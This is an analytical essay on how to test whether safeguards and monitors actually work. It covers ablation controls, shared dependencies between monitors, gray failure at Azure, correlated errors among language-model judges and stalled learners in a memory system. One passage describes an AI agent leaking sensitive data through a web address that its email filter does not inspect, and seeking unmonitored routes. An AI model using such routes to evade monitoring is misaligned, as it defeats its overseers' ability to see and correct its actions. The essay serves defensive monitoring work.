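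Together, the two support the conclusion that the control worked, because it would work if operated and it was operated. The requirement to cover a whole period matters because passing a test on one day doesn't establish what happened in the other months. However, the judgement about design is a prediction, and an auditor who only reads the code can get it wrong, as with Wu's alert for a lost language model. The argument also doesn't show whether the same errors would have been caught without the control.

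NIST's glossary entry for *control effectiveness* comes closer to that last point. It defines effectiveness as whether a control contributes to reducing risk, and a contribution only makes sense in comparison with what would happen without the control.

### Effect as a difference

The effect of a mechanism is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it, all else held the same. Since outcomes vary from case to case, the comparison is between averages:

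effect under conditions c = average outcome with the mechanism under c − average outcome without it under c

Suppose 30% of the shop's returning customers have to explain a problem they already explained in an earlier chat. That figure alone can't show whether the memory helps, because many customers might paste in their old explanation unprompted. An ablation can show this by comparing the system with and without one mechanism, in this case the memory. If 70% have to repeat themselves when the memory is off, the memory lowers the rate by 40 percentage points. If 30% do, the memory has no effect on this outcome, however many records it stores.

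Language models complicate the comparison because they can answer the same message differently each time. The same problem arises in software fault injection, where researchers commonly compare a faulty run with a fault-free one, the "golden run", and count any deviation as a sign that the error has spread. Winter (2023) points out that this gives spurious results when the program is non-deterministic, because two fault-free runs can also differ. For the shop, one reply with the memory and one without it prove very little. The shop has to repeat each case many times with and without the memory, and the difference between the two conditions has to be distinguishable from the variation within each.

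### Why an ablation needs two controls

An ablation can show no difference for at least three reasons: the mechanism does nothing, the switch meant to turn it off didn't work, or the measurement can't detect the effect. A positive control is a case where a difference must appear if the experiment is working. To apply one to the memory, the shop could paste the customer's earlier explanation into the model's instructions by hand. If customers still have to repeat themselves as often as before, the fault lies in the measurement or in how the model uses the information, and the experiment can't yet show whether the memory stores and finds the right records.

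An ablation may find a difference caused by something else that changed between the two conditions. A negative control tests for this with a case where the mechanism has nothing to work with, so there should be no difference. New customers, for example, have no history for the memory to use. If switching the memory on seems to help them too, perhaps because the two conditions ran on different days or model versions, the result for returning customers isn't trustworthy either.

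When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that one user's private data never reached another, they also required, as a positive control, that each user could retrieve their own data by the same route. Without that condition, a database that returned nothing to anybody would have received a perfect score.

A positive control also caught a problem in their test of the part that refuses outdated write requests. Each of the 200 repetitions submitted an outdated request, which the system should refuse, and a current one, which it should accept. In one repetition the system failed to accept the current request because the part that writes to the database was briefly unavailable. The system wouldn't have accepted an outdated request then either, so a test with only outdated requests could have counted that repetition as a success. The team reported 199 out of 200 and did not rerun the test to get a perfect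 score.

Holding all else the same is difficult. The same team withdrew its figure for the overhead of governance controls, which came from comparing two kinds of write that also differed in whether they reused a database connection and in a setting for how the database saves to disk. The team's later ablation of a stalled learner was much better controlled. It changed only the kind of identifier attached to each request, and it included a negative control in which the learner received no useful feedback and correctly learned nothing.

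### Hard cases for the definition

An ablation can miss the effect of a working safeguard that is rarely needed. Suppose the refund tool refuses any refund over 500 dollars unless an employee approves it, and one request in 50,000 is that large. If the shop runs an ablation on 10,000 ordinary requests, there is an 82% chance that none exceeds the limit. The measured effect would then be zero, the same as for a broken safeguard.

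The definition deals with this by specifying the conditions. The safeguard's average effect over all traffic is tiny, because it equals the effect on large requests multiplied by the share of requests that are large. On a large request, though, it may determine whether the shop loses the money. The shop therefore has to create that condition, for instance by requesting a 900-dollar refund on a test account, once with the limit on and once with it off. Ordinary operation can't substitute for such a test. At Three Mile Island, the closed valves on the emergency pumps' lines made no difference to the plant's output until the main pumps stopped. Operators of standby equipment also repeat these tests periodically, because a passing result goes out of date.

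Bhardwaj and colleagues' evidence table uses the empty-set sign for mechanisms measured as ineffective, and gives it to both their learning system and a pipeline meant to improve an agent's skills. The learning system had thousands of chances to form a preference and formed none. But the pipeline has never completed a cycle, because it finds no candidate to work on each time it starts, and they note that there is nothing to score. "Not yet tested under its own conditions" would be a more accurate label for the pipeline.

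**Two mechanisms can do the same job.** Suppose the shop adds a second harmful-content filter, B, behind its existing filter, A, and sends 1,000 harmful messages through each arrangement on a test bench.

| Filters running | Harmful messages that get through |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 |
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 60 |
| Both | 40 |

With both filters running, switching off A lets 20 more messages through, and switching off B lets 10 more through. Someone who switched them off one at a time might conclude that neither matters much and remove both, which would let through another 960. The answer depends on whether "without it" means with the other filter still running or with no filter at all. A adds little when B is running, but each filter is highly effective alone.

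Overlap of this kind also hides failures. If A stops working, the outcome worsens only from 40 to 60 per thousand harmful messages. A shop with few harmful messages could miss that change for months and believe it still had two working filters. To find out whether each filter works, the shop has to test it with the other one switched off. Testing every combination is thorough but soon takes much more work, since the number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism and reaches 1,024 for ten.

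A mechanism can make a large difference and still not be effective. Bhardwaj and colleagues once turned on adaptive ranking by default, which lets a learner adjust how much weight the search gives to different kinds of evidence. Most of the learner's options had no real feedback behind them, so two identical questions could get different weightings unrelated to anything the system had observed. The team withdrew the default one release later. A test that looked only for a change in the rankings would have passed this feature. An ablation therefore needs an oracle that determines whether the results are better with the mechanism or without it. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their reliability tests to fail when a mechanism does nothing or does the wrong thing.

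Averages can hide harm as well. A new filter might stop 50 more abusive messages a week but also block 400 more harmless ones. A comparison that counted only abusive messages would show an improvement.

By the definition used here, a mechanism built for live use is not effective if it works only in testing. NIST's security control *CA-2 Control Assessments* requires organizations to assess controls "in the system and its environment of operation". Wu's safety wrapper would have failed such an assessment because it relied on a command missing from the live machine.

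A working mechanism can show no effect in live use. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their learner, it formed preferences in the ablation, but all 165 of its options in the team's own live database stayed at their starting value. Live use had returned only twelve outcomes, all exactly neutral, which gave the learner no basis for forming preferences. Live use therefore hadn't yet tested whether the repair works.

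## What makes an observer independent

Live use can't show that a component works unless something observes the result, and that observer can fail for the same reasons as the component. The observer's independence is a matter of degree and depends on what the two share. Even a check that runs as a separate program can read the component's logs, call the same library and run on the same server, though people tend to treat any such check as fully independent.

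| What they may share | Example: a monitor for the shop's refund tool | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | It counts the success codes in the refund tool's log | Trace each number back to whatever first recorded it |
| Standard of success | It takes the right amount from the refund tool's own calculation | Ask what would define the right amount if the tool were wrong |
| Code | Both convert currencies with the same faulty function | List the libraries and helper programs that both call |
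| Model and training data | One language model decides on refunds and grades the decisions | Compare the errors of decider and grader on cases with known answers |
| Host and network | One server outage stops both the refunds and the alerts | Shut the server down and see whether an alert arrives |
| People who configure them | One engineer misread the returns policy and wrote both sets of rules | Have someone else derive the rules from the policy |

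The definition of an independent observer covers only its evidence and its standard of success. Any code, models, machines and people it shares with the component also matter, because one fault in them can disable both the component and the observer, or make both err on the same cases.

People are probably the easiest of these to overlook. Wu's alert for a lost language model and the unit test it passed were separate pieces of code, but both relied on the same mistaken belief about what the log would contain.

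An operator can knowingly accept a shared dependency. For example, a process check on the refund tool's own server will detect a crash of the tool but not a crash of the server, so another check has to run elsewhere to detect that.

### Reading a component's records without trusting them

A monitor can read a component's stored state and still have an independent standard of success. Bhardwaj and colleagues' check for a stalled learner used the learner's own numbers, but its standard came from the design, which a broken learner could not change.

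The shop can check its memory in the same way. A monitor reads the note about the customer's bank account directly from the database and compares it with the transcript of the chat in which she mentioned closing the account. The comparison will show whether the memory lost or garbled the note, but not whether a later reply used it.

A monitor can gather outside evidence and still miss errors if it compares that evidence with a figure from the tool it is checking. Suppose a refund tool applies the wrong tax rate and sends 38 dollars instead of 40. The monitor fetches the payment company's statement and compares it with the amount that the tool requested. Both figures are 38, so the monitor passes this refund and every other one that the tool miscalculates. This check would catch a lost payment, but to catch a wrong amount, the monitor needs the order record and the shop's policy.

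### Checking at the ends

A check inside a system covers only the step where it is placed. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark used this point to argue that some functions can be complete and correct only if the programs at the ends of a system take part in them.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer's disk to another's. The disk can misread the file, a program can garble it while moving it through memory, the network can lose a packet, and either computer can crash. The paper recommends a check at the end instead of a safeguard against each of these faults. The receiving computer reads the copy back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and returns it for comparison with the original's checksum.

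The paper also describes a network at MIT that checked packets on every link between machines. Programmers knew about these checks and assumed that their files arrived intact. Then one of the gateway computers joining the networks began to swap two bytes about once every million bytes while copying data within its memory. The link checks did not detect the errors because they covered data only as it travelled between machines. The errors got into the source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

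Saltzer, Reed and Clark treated the inner checks as a way to improve performance, because resending one lost packet is quicker than resending a whole file. For the shop's refunds, the ends are the customer's request and her bank account. Checks on the steps between them can speed up a repair, but they can't establish that the refund reached her.

### Gray failure

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has had many cases in which internal checks passed while users had problems. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, call this pattern differential observability, meaning that different parties see the same system differently. They define a gray failure as a state in which at least one user finds a system unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy.

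| | User finds no problem | User finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer reports "healthy"** | The system works, or has a fault too small to matter yet | Gray failure |
| **Observer reports "unhealthy"** | Early warning, or false alarm | Failure visible to both, such as a crash |

In one type of incident, virtual machines (rented computers that share physical hardware) lost most of their network connection, for instance because of a faulty driver. The service monitored them through heartbeats, regular messages that confirm a machine is alive. But each heartbeat went to a program on the same physical host, and that program forwarded it to the manager by its own route. The heartbeats never used the broken connection, so nothing triggered a repair until a customer reported the problem.

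A wrong observation can also trigger the wrong repair. A bug in how a storage server reported its resources hid its lack of capacity from the manager, which kept sending it data. The server kept crashing, restarting and receiving more data until the manager took it out of service as beyond repair. That increased the load on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on their experience at Azure and give no count. Their "user" can be a person, a program or another system, so a component's user is often another component. In the shop's assistant, the language model uses the retriever, and the customer uses the language model. A gray failure is not necessarily silent, since a customer's complaint is a signal that somebody could act on.

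Comparing many users' observations can help locate a fault. *Deepview* describes a system in use at Azure that combines virtual disk failure reports from across the service. With this system, the number of failures that engineers could not classify fell from tens of thousands to several hundred.

### Panorama turns callers into observers

Several of the same researchers built a failure detector on this idea, described in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018). The paper starts from the fact that when a component fails, the programs that call it usually detect the failure, because they get an error or wait too long for an answer. Programmers typically write the calling program to handle this itself, for example by retrying or closing the connection, without reporting the failure to any other program.

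Their system, Panorama, makes callers report what they encounter:

1. A tool analyses the source code and finds the places where one process or thread calls another.
2. At those places it inserts code that reports errors and successes. Each report names the caller, the component it called and the operation it was attempting.
3. A store beside each process collects the reports and exchanges them with other stores that follow the same component.
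4. For each kind of operation, Panorama summarizes the recent reports from each caller and takes a majority across callers.

The first version of Panorama missed a failure in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A corrupted packet had killed the thread that processes requests, but the heartbeats continued. Other threads could still send it requests, because sending one only meant adding it to a queue with room for about two billion. A successful send therefore showed only that the queue was accepting requests. The researchers changed Panorama to record such a request as pending until a reply or some other sign of completion arrives, and to count it against the component if none does.

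They then reproduced 15 gray failures that had severely disrupted four widely used systems. Panorama detected all 15, each within seven seconds. The systems' built-in detectors and two other detectors had 300 seconds per failure and between them caught only one, after 86 seconds. The choice of failures somewhat favours Panorama, because in every case the original system had appeared healthy during the outage. Panorama's advantage was smaller on ordinary crashes, and in one of the eight cases reported the built-in detector was slightly faster.

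False alarms were rare. In 25 hours of normal running, 705 of 797,219 verdicts were unhealthy, all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. Panorama slowed the monitored systems by less than 3%.

For the shop, this method would report timeouts and error messages from the language model's calls to the retriever. It would not catch the retriever supplying last month's returns policy, because a well-formed old page raises no error. A caller is a good source of evidence, but it detects only the failures it is written to check for. Some callers in Panorama did check content, such as whether a reply carried the right signature.

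Panorama's majority vote also failed in one test, declaring a healthy ZooKeeper leader unhealthy when many callers were overloaded at once and reported their own slowness as the leader's. When only one caller was overloaded, the others outvoted its false report.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

A second monitor adds protection only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If two monitors miss a share m₁ and m₂ of failures, the share that both miss is:

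P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same failures. For two monitors that each miss 10%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 4.5 percentage points and brings the joint miss rate to 5.5%.

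| Correlation of misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between two monitors' misses raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the monitors are better. If each monitor misses 10% of failures, a correlation of 0.5 makes the joint miss rate 5.5 times what it would be if they were independent. If each misses 1%, the joint miss rate is about 50 times as high.

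A single shared dependency can produce a correlation this large. Suppose both monitors run on one server, and the server is down during 5% of failures. Their other misses are independent, and each monitor misses 10% of failures overall. The joint miss rate is then about 5.3%, and the correlation is 0.47. Moving one monitor to another server can bring the joint rate below 5%, which improving the monitors can't do while they share that server.

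The correlation can also be misleadingly low when the overlap is complete. If one monitor misses 10% of failures and the other misses 1%, and the first misses every failure that the second misses, the correlation is only 0.30. An operator should therefore measure the joint miss rate directly, which requires a set of known failures and a record of which monitors caught each one.

### Separate teams can make the same mistakes

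One way to try to make failures independent is to have two teams write the same program without talking to each other. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each one on a million random inputs.

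The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed.

In a 1990 follow-up analysis with Susan Brilliant, they found that different programmers had made equivalent logical errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the mistakes were different but caused failures on the same awkward inputs. Having programs written separately removes shared code and, to some extent, shared people, but the programs still share a specification and the difficulty of the problem.

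The experiment does not show that a second version is useless. It shows that nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates.

### Language models as judges

The same question about training data arises when operators use one language model to judge another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. One dataset covers 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another dataset, from a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

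Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator therefore can't establish that two models are independent just by checking that they come from different providers.

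The same researchers then used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated some models from its own provider by a particularly large amount. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had gotten wrong.

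Judges of free-text answers show a similar pattern. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without a reference solution. The judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, beyond the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. The average correlation between score and overlap was 0.84.

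Much of that correlation could reflect quality, since capable models resemble capable judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. They note that their results are correlations and do not establish a cause.

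**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work finding that judges can also favour output from models in their own family, including when they follow a written marking scheme. It also cites evidence that simple comparisons can mix this bias with real differences in quality, since the preferred answers may be better. Only cases with verifiable answers can separate the two.

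### How many judges a panel is worth

A common remedy is to take a vote among several models. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula converts them into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ above zero, this number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Its majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The study counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and it deliberately included many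 items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91 to 93% accurate but made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For two judges that each err 8% of the time, the joint-miss formula gives a factor of 7.4 at the measured correlation of 0.56, close to the observed 7.7.

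*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a panel that checked product labels for online shops. The panel's 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each judge individually.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
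| Hossain and colleagues, models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number measures how much statistical evidence the votes contain. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They added five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on the first dataset. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three-company panel. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel's vote was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

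The studies disagree about whether a judge from a different model family is more independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. In Hossain and colleagues' main test of small models, pairs from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than pairs from different families, but on another dataset they shared more. An operator choosing a judge should therefore measure how often it makes the same errors as the component on the kind of case it will judge.

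Giving the judge an outside standard may help more than adding judges. If the shop gives its judge the current returns policy and requires it to cite the passage it relies on, the verdict depends less on what the judge learned in training. The judge can still misread the policy in the same way as the model that wrote the reply.

### The case against a separate monitor

Separating a monitor from the system it checks also limits what it can detect. McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that a monitor receives only what the system exposes to it, so it misses any route that its designers did not anticipate. In the paper's example, an AI agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks the emails for sensitive information. The agent puts sensitive data into a web address, which the filter doesn't check, and opens the page.

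McCann adds that small gaps in coverage build up. If a monitor covers 99% of routes and each action has an independent 1% chance of taking an uncovered one, the chance that at least one of n actions goes unobserved is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. A separate log can also gradually stop matching what the system did, for instance because someone changes the system without updating the logging.

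The proposed alternative is to prevent the program from acting directly. It can only describe an action, and a single gate checks each description, performs or refuses the action, and records the result, so no action can bypass the record. McCann works at Mashin, Inc., the company that publishes the proofs behind this design, and acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would have to be rebuilt to use it and that the gate will enforce a bad policy as strictly as a good one.

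The point about blind spots is sound, and the heartbeats at Azure are an example. The arithmetic is less convincing, because real actions are rarely independent draws from a pool of routes. The refund tool uses the same route every time, so a monitor records either all of its refunds or none. Unobserved actions are also usually harmless. If one action in 1,000 does damage, regardless of its route, the chance that 1,000 actions include a damaging one that the monitor misses is about 1%. The chance would be higher for an agent that seeks out unmonitored routes, because its damaging actions would tend to be the unobserved ones.

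The gate doesn't remove the need for an outside observer either. Its record would show that the refund tool requested 40 dollars and that the gate sent the request, but not whether the customer received the money. Her bank could reject the transfer and the record would still be complete and correct. Similarly, the light at Three Mile Island showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent.

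Access and independence therefore serve different purposes. A monitor close to the component can detect causes and intermediate steps, but it is more likely to share the component's code and server. An outside monitor shares less with the component but also detects less. Huang and colleagues recommended more access to the virtual machines, where performance counters inside each machine would have shown that network traffic had collapsed. Those counters are derived signals, but unlike the heartbeats, they change when the connection fails.

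The shop can use both kinds of evidence by having a program match the gate's record of refunds against the payment company's statement each night. If a refund is in the record but not on the statement, it never went through. If the statement shows a refund that is missing from the record, that refund took a route the gate doesn't monitor. This check works because the payment company lists every payment. No comparable list exists for leaked data, so the case for a single gate is much stronger there.

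### A better component can weaken its monitor

An operator who measures a monitor once may not be able to rely on the figure after the component is upgraded. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show why in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a safety monitor that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The monitor was quite independent by the standards of this section, because it used a different sensor from the driving network and contained no machine learning.

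The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 test drives. They then replayed the drives with the monitor to see how many crashes it would have prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
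| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The extra training made the network drive more safely but made the monitor less effective. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were of kinds that the monitor could not prevent. In heavy traffic, the car crashed 18% more often after the extra training. Averaged over all traffic conditions, a crash rate estimate that assumed the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes as before would have been 39% too low.

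The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. The monitor also reduced crashes for every version of the network, but the simulation did not include crashes that the monitor itself might cause, for example through needless braking.

A detection rate therefore describes how well a monitor works with a particular component. If the shop switches to a retriever that never returns empty results but still sometimes returns an outdated page, a monitor that is good at spotting empty results will catch a smaller share of the new retriever's failures. The shop has to measure the monitor's detection rate again with the new retriever.

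## Observing memory, retrieval and learning components

Panorama can only report failures that a caller detects. A memory system that has stopped learning still returns plausible memories, so its callers have no sign of the failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues had this problem with SuperLocalMemory, their open-source memory system, and had to look for evidence in its database.

Their account covers one codebase on two machines, and the people who wrote the software also wrote the report. They came across the ten faults while running the system for about a month, without a systematic search, so the count does not give a fault rate. Ten is also a minimum, because the list would omit any idle mechanism that nobody looked into. The team's eleven test scenarios, many of which deliberately break something and check the response, found none of the ten.

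### Ten faults as the operator saw them

| Mechanism | What the operator saw | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that weights search methods | 1,405 uses recorded in one store, with recent timestamps | It preferred no option over any other |
| Learner that rates sources | 629 observations recorded | Every source still had its starting average |
| Trust-weighted forgetting | A configured feature that ran for every fact | Every fact faded at the normal rate |
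| Recall-health monitor | "Healthy" | Search by meaning was off for over an hour |
| Availability gate | Error 503 on every route | The store was working |
| Database start-up | "No such column" | The store was valid but old, and start-up needed a column that a later upgrade step would add |
| Editor plugin | The correct version everywhere | Two versions served one store, and a private data folder made a 611 MB store look like 28 KB |
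| Write-error message | One message | Three unrelated causes |
| Cost of governance controls | A small, measured cost | A subtraction of two kinds of write that were not comparable |
| Benchmark command | A documented command | It ran a three-year-old release |

The cost figure and the benchmark command come from an earlier version of the team's paper, not from the software. Querying the database could not have settled every case either. For example, to find the plugin fault, someone has to list the running copies of the software and the folder each one opens.

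The team built the recall-health monitor to provide a way to restart a stalled worker, which an earlier version of the paper had promised. The monitor ran a test search to check whether search by meaning was working, so it was judging health from output it controlled. It also ignored empty results, which are the main symptom of failure in the embedder, the part that turns text into numbers so that a search can compare meanings.

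Bhardwaj and colleagues are too strict in concluding that a liveness check must not take its signal from the output of the component it checks, and their broader claim about derived signals is too strict as well. If the monitor had searched for an item that was certainly in the store, an empty result would have been conclusive evidence of a fault.

### A learner that grew confident without evidence

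SuperLocalMemory searches in several ways at once, including by meaning, keyword and date, and combines the results. A learner decides how much weight each method gets by choosing from a list of sets of weights, and it should increasingly choose the sets that lead to useful memories.

For each option, the learner keeps a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, define the distribution, and its mean is α / (α + β). Every option starts at Beta(1, 1), where all success rates are equally plausible and the mean is 1/2. After each use, or "play", the learner receives a reward r between 0 and 1 and updates both numbers:

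α ← α + r  and  β ← β + (1 − r)

The updated distribution is the option's posterior. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one random value from each option's posterior and chooses the option with the highest value. It tends to choose options with a good record, but it sometimes chooses options with little record because their draws vary widely.

A reward of 1 raises the mean and a reward of 0 lowers it. A reward of exactly 1/2 adds a half to both α and β. After n such rewards, the posterior is Beta(1 + n/2, 1 + n/2), with these properties:

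- The mean is still 1/2.
- The variance is 1 / (4(n + 3)), which shrinks as n grows.
- One further reward of 1 moves the mean by 1 / (2(n + 3)).

| Neutral rewards so far | Posterior | Standard deviation | Shift in the mean from one reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.167 |
| 20 | Beta(11, 11) | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| 200 | Beta(101, 101) | 0.035 | 0.0025 |

A new option needs one good result to raise its mean above 0.6. After 200 neutral rewards, it needs 51 good results in a row, because the learner in effect counts each neutral reward as further evidence that the option is average.

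SuperLocalMemory gave a neutral reward whenever a play ended without any evidence. In August 2026 the team read the posteriors in three stores, which together held 459 options and 5,657 plays. For every option, α and β had each grown by exactly half that option's plays, so every mean was 1/2. Only the team can inspect these stores, which are its own, but it has published its queries.

The pattern shows only that the rewards for each option averaged 1/2, which an even mixture of ones and zeros would also produce. Such a mixture is very unlikely here, because every option would have to split evenly. The options had about 12 plays each, and 12 all-or-nothing results split evenly only 23% of the time even when good and bad results are equally likely. An option with an odd number of plays can't split evenly at all. For the learner that rates sources, the individual rewards are on record, and all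 629 are 0.5.

A learner in this state chooses partly according to how often it has already played each option, which is unrelated to how useful the option is. This happens because options with different numbers of plays have posteriors of different widths. The team had first written, incorrectly, that the learner would choose uniformly at random. In a million simulated draws from Beta(1, 1), Beta(10, 10) and Beta(100, 100), the widest distribution produced the highest value 45% of the time and the other two 29% and 26%.

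### Two correct rules that blocked every reward

The learner's reward for a play should depend on what the agent does next in the same conversation. The reward should be high if the agent uses the memories it received. The software therefore has to match each recall to a conversation.

Recalls made through an agent's front end carried placeholder identifiers, which the software generates when a caller supplies none. The part that matches outcomes rejects placeholders because they don't identify a real conversation. Both rules are reasonable and neither part had a failing test, but together the rules prevented any evidence about the agent's behaviour from reaching the learner.

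The record that links each play to its later outcome also held only four entries for the 5,657 plays, and none had received an outcome. A setting had turned off writing to that record on 27 July 2026. The team observed these defects at different times and on overlapping sets of data, so it can't tell which defect caused which part of the learner's history.

The team later found an eleventh fault of the same kind. The software calculates an outcome score as 0.5 plus bonuses minus penalties, so an outcome with no evidence scored 0.5. All 492 scores in the team's store were exactly 0.5. Another part of the system used these scores as training labels and treated 0.5 as moderately good, so a failure that left no evidence would have counted as a moderate success.

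### A forgetting rule that changed nothing

The trust-weighted forgetting rule should make a source's facts fade 2.5 times as fast as normal when trust in the source is 0.25 and κ, the weight given to distrust, is 2. The rule never had this effect because the code found no author column in its table of facts.

The missing column was in a neighbouring table, which records where facts came from. Each of the table's 4,340 rows had an author, and another part of the same software was already reading that column. Pointing the rule at this table would only partly fix the problem, because the table covers only 69.8% of the facts. Of the authors listed, 3,997 are coded identifiers, 237 are recorded as "unknown", and only 106 are readable names. The team has not yet made this change.

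### Two checks on the stored state

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote two small checks that read the database and return a verdict. One tests whether a learner's posterior means have moved from their starting values. The other examines code that runs only if certain tables and columns exist, and determines whether it can run on this particular store. If a column is missing, the check searches the other tables for it.

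| Check | Applied to | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the mean moved? | Learner that weights search methods | Stalled | 165 of 165 options, 1,405 plays |
| Has the mean moved? | Learner that rates sources | Stalled | 37 of 37 sources, 629 observations |
| Can the path run here? | Trust-weighted forgetting | Requirement satisfied elsewhere | 4,340 rows in another table, covering 69.8% of facts |

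The check on the mean has several known errors:

- It mistakes balanced evidence for none. An option with 50 good results and 50 bad ones has learned that it is average, but the check calls it stalled. Keeping the individual rewards would settle which it is.
- It returns "moving" if even one option has moved, so one live option can hide 164 stalled ones.
- It compares means, not whole distributions, so it can't distinguish an option with two neutral rewards from one with 200.
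- It inspects only the two learners named in its code.

An early version also counted options as stalled when nobody had ever played them. The check now requires a minimum number of observations for each option and otherwise reports that it has too little data.

The team also warns that, because the software caps α and β, an option at the cap could pass as moving even if all its rewards were neutral. This error is possible if the check compares α and β with the number of plays, as one passage of the paper describes, but not if it compares means, as another describes. Neutral rewards bring α and β to the cap together, so the mean stays at 1/2.

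The check on guarded code, like other evidence about reachability, is conclusive only when it finds something missing. Its first version also wrongly reported that its remedy required no data to be filled in. It had counted the populated rows in the neighbouring table, but three in ten facts had no author there.

### The ablation and its limits

The team repaired the identifiers and stopped treating a play without evidence as neutral. It then tested the learning path under three conditions, with 120 recalls in each. The stored facts, workload, random seed and production code were the same in all three.

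| Condition | Outcome records written | Plays that earned a reward | Options that moved | Largest shift in a mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder identifier, as in the defect | 0 | 0 | 0 of 0 | 0 |
| Conversation identifier, agent uses what it recalled | 120 | 120 | 82 of 82 | 0.343 |
| Conversation identifier, agent does something unrelated | 120 | 0 | 0 of 0 | 0 |

With the repair, rewards reached every option the learner used. The software also wrote all 120 outcome records in the unrelated-action condition, so if the options had moved there, the learner would have been drawing rewards from the existence of a record rather than from the agent's behaviour. Repeated runs gave the same verdicts, with 73 to 82 options in use.

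This result shows that an agent's behaviour can change the learner's posterior. The experiment generated that behaviour, so the result can't show whether the learner would learn anything useful from real use. The experiment also didn't measure whether search results improved or whether an operator would agree with the learned preferences.

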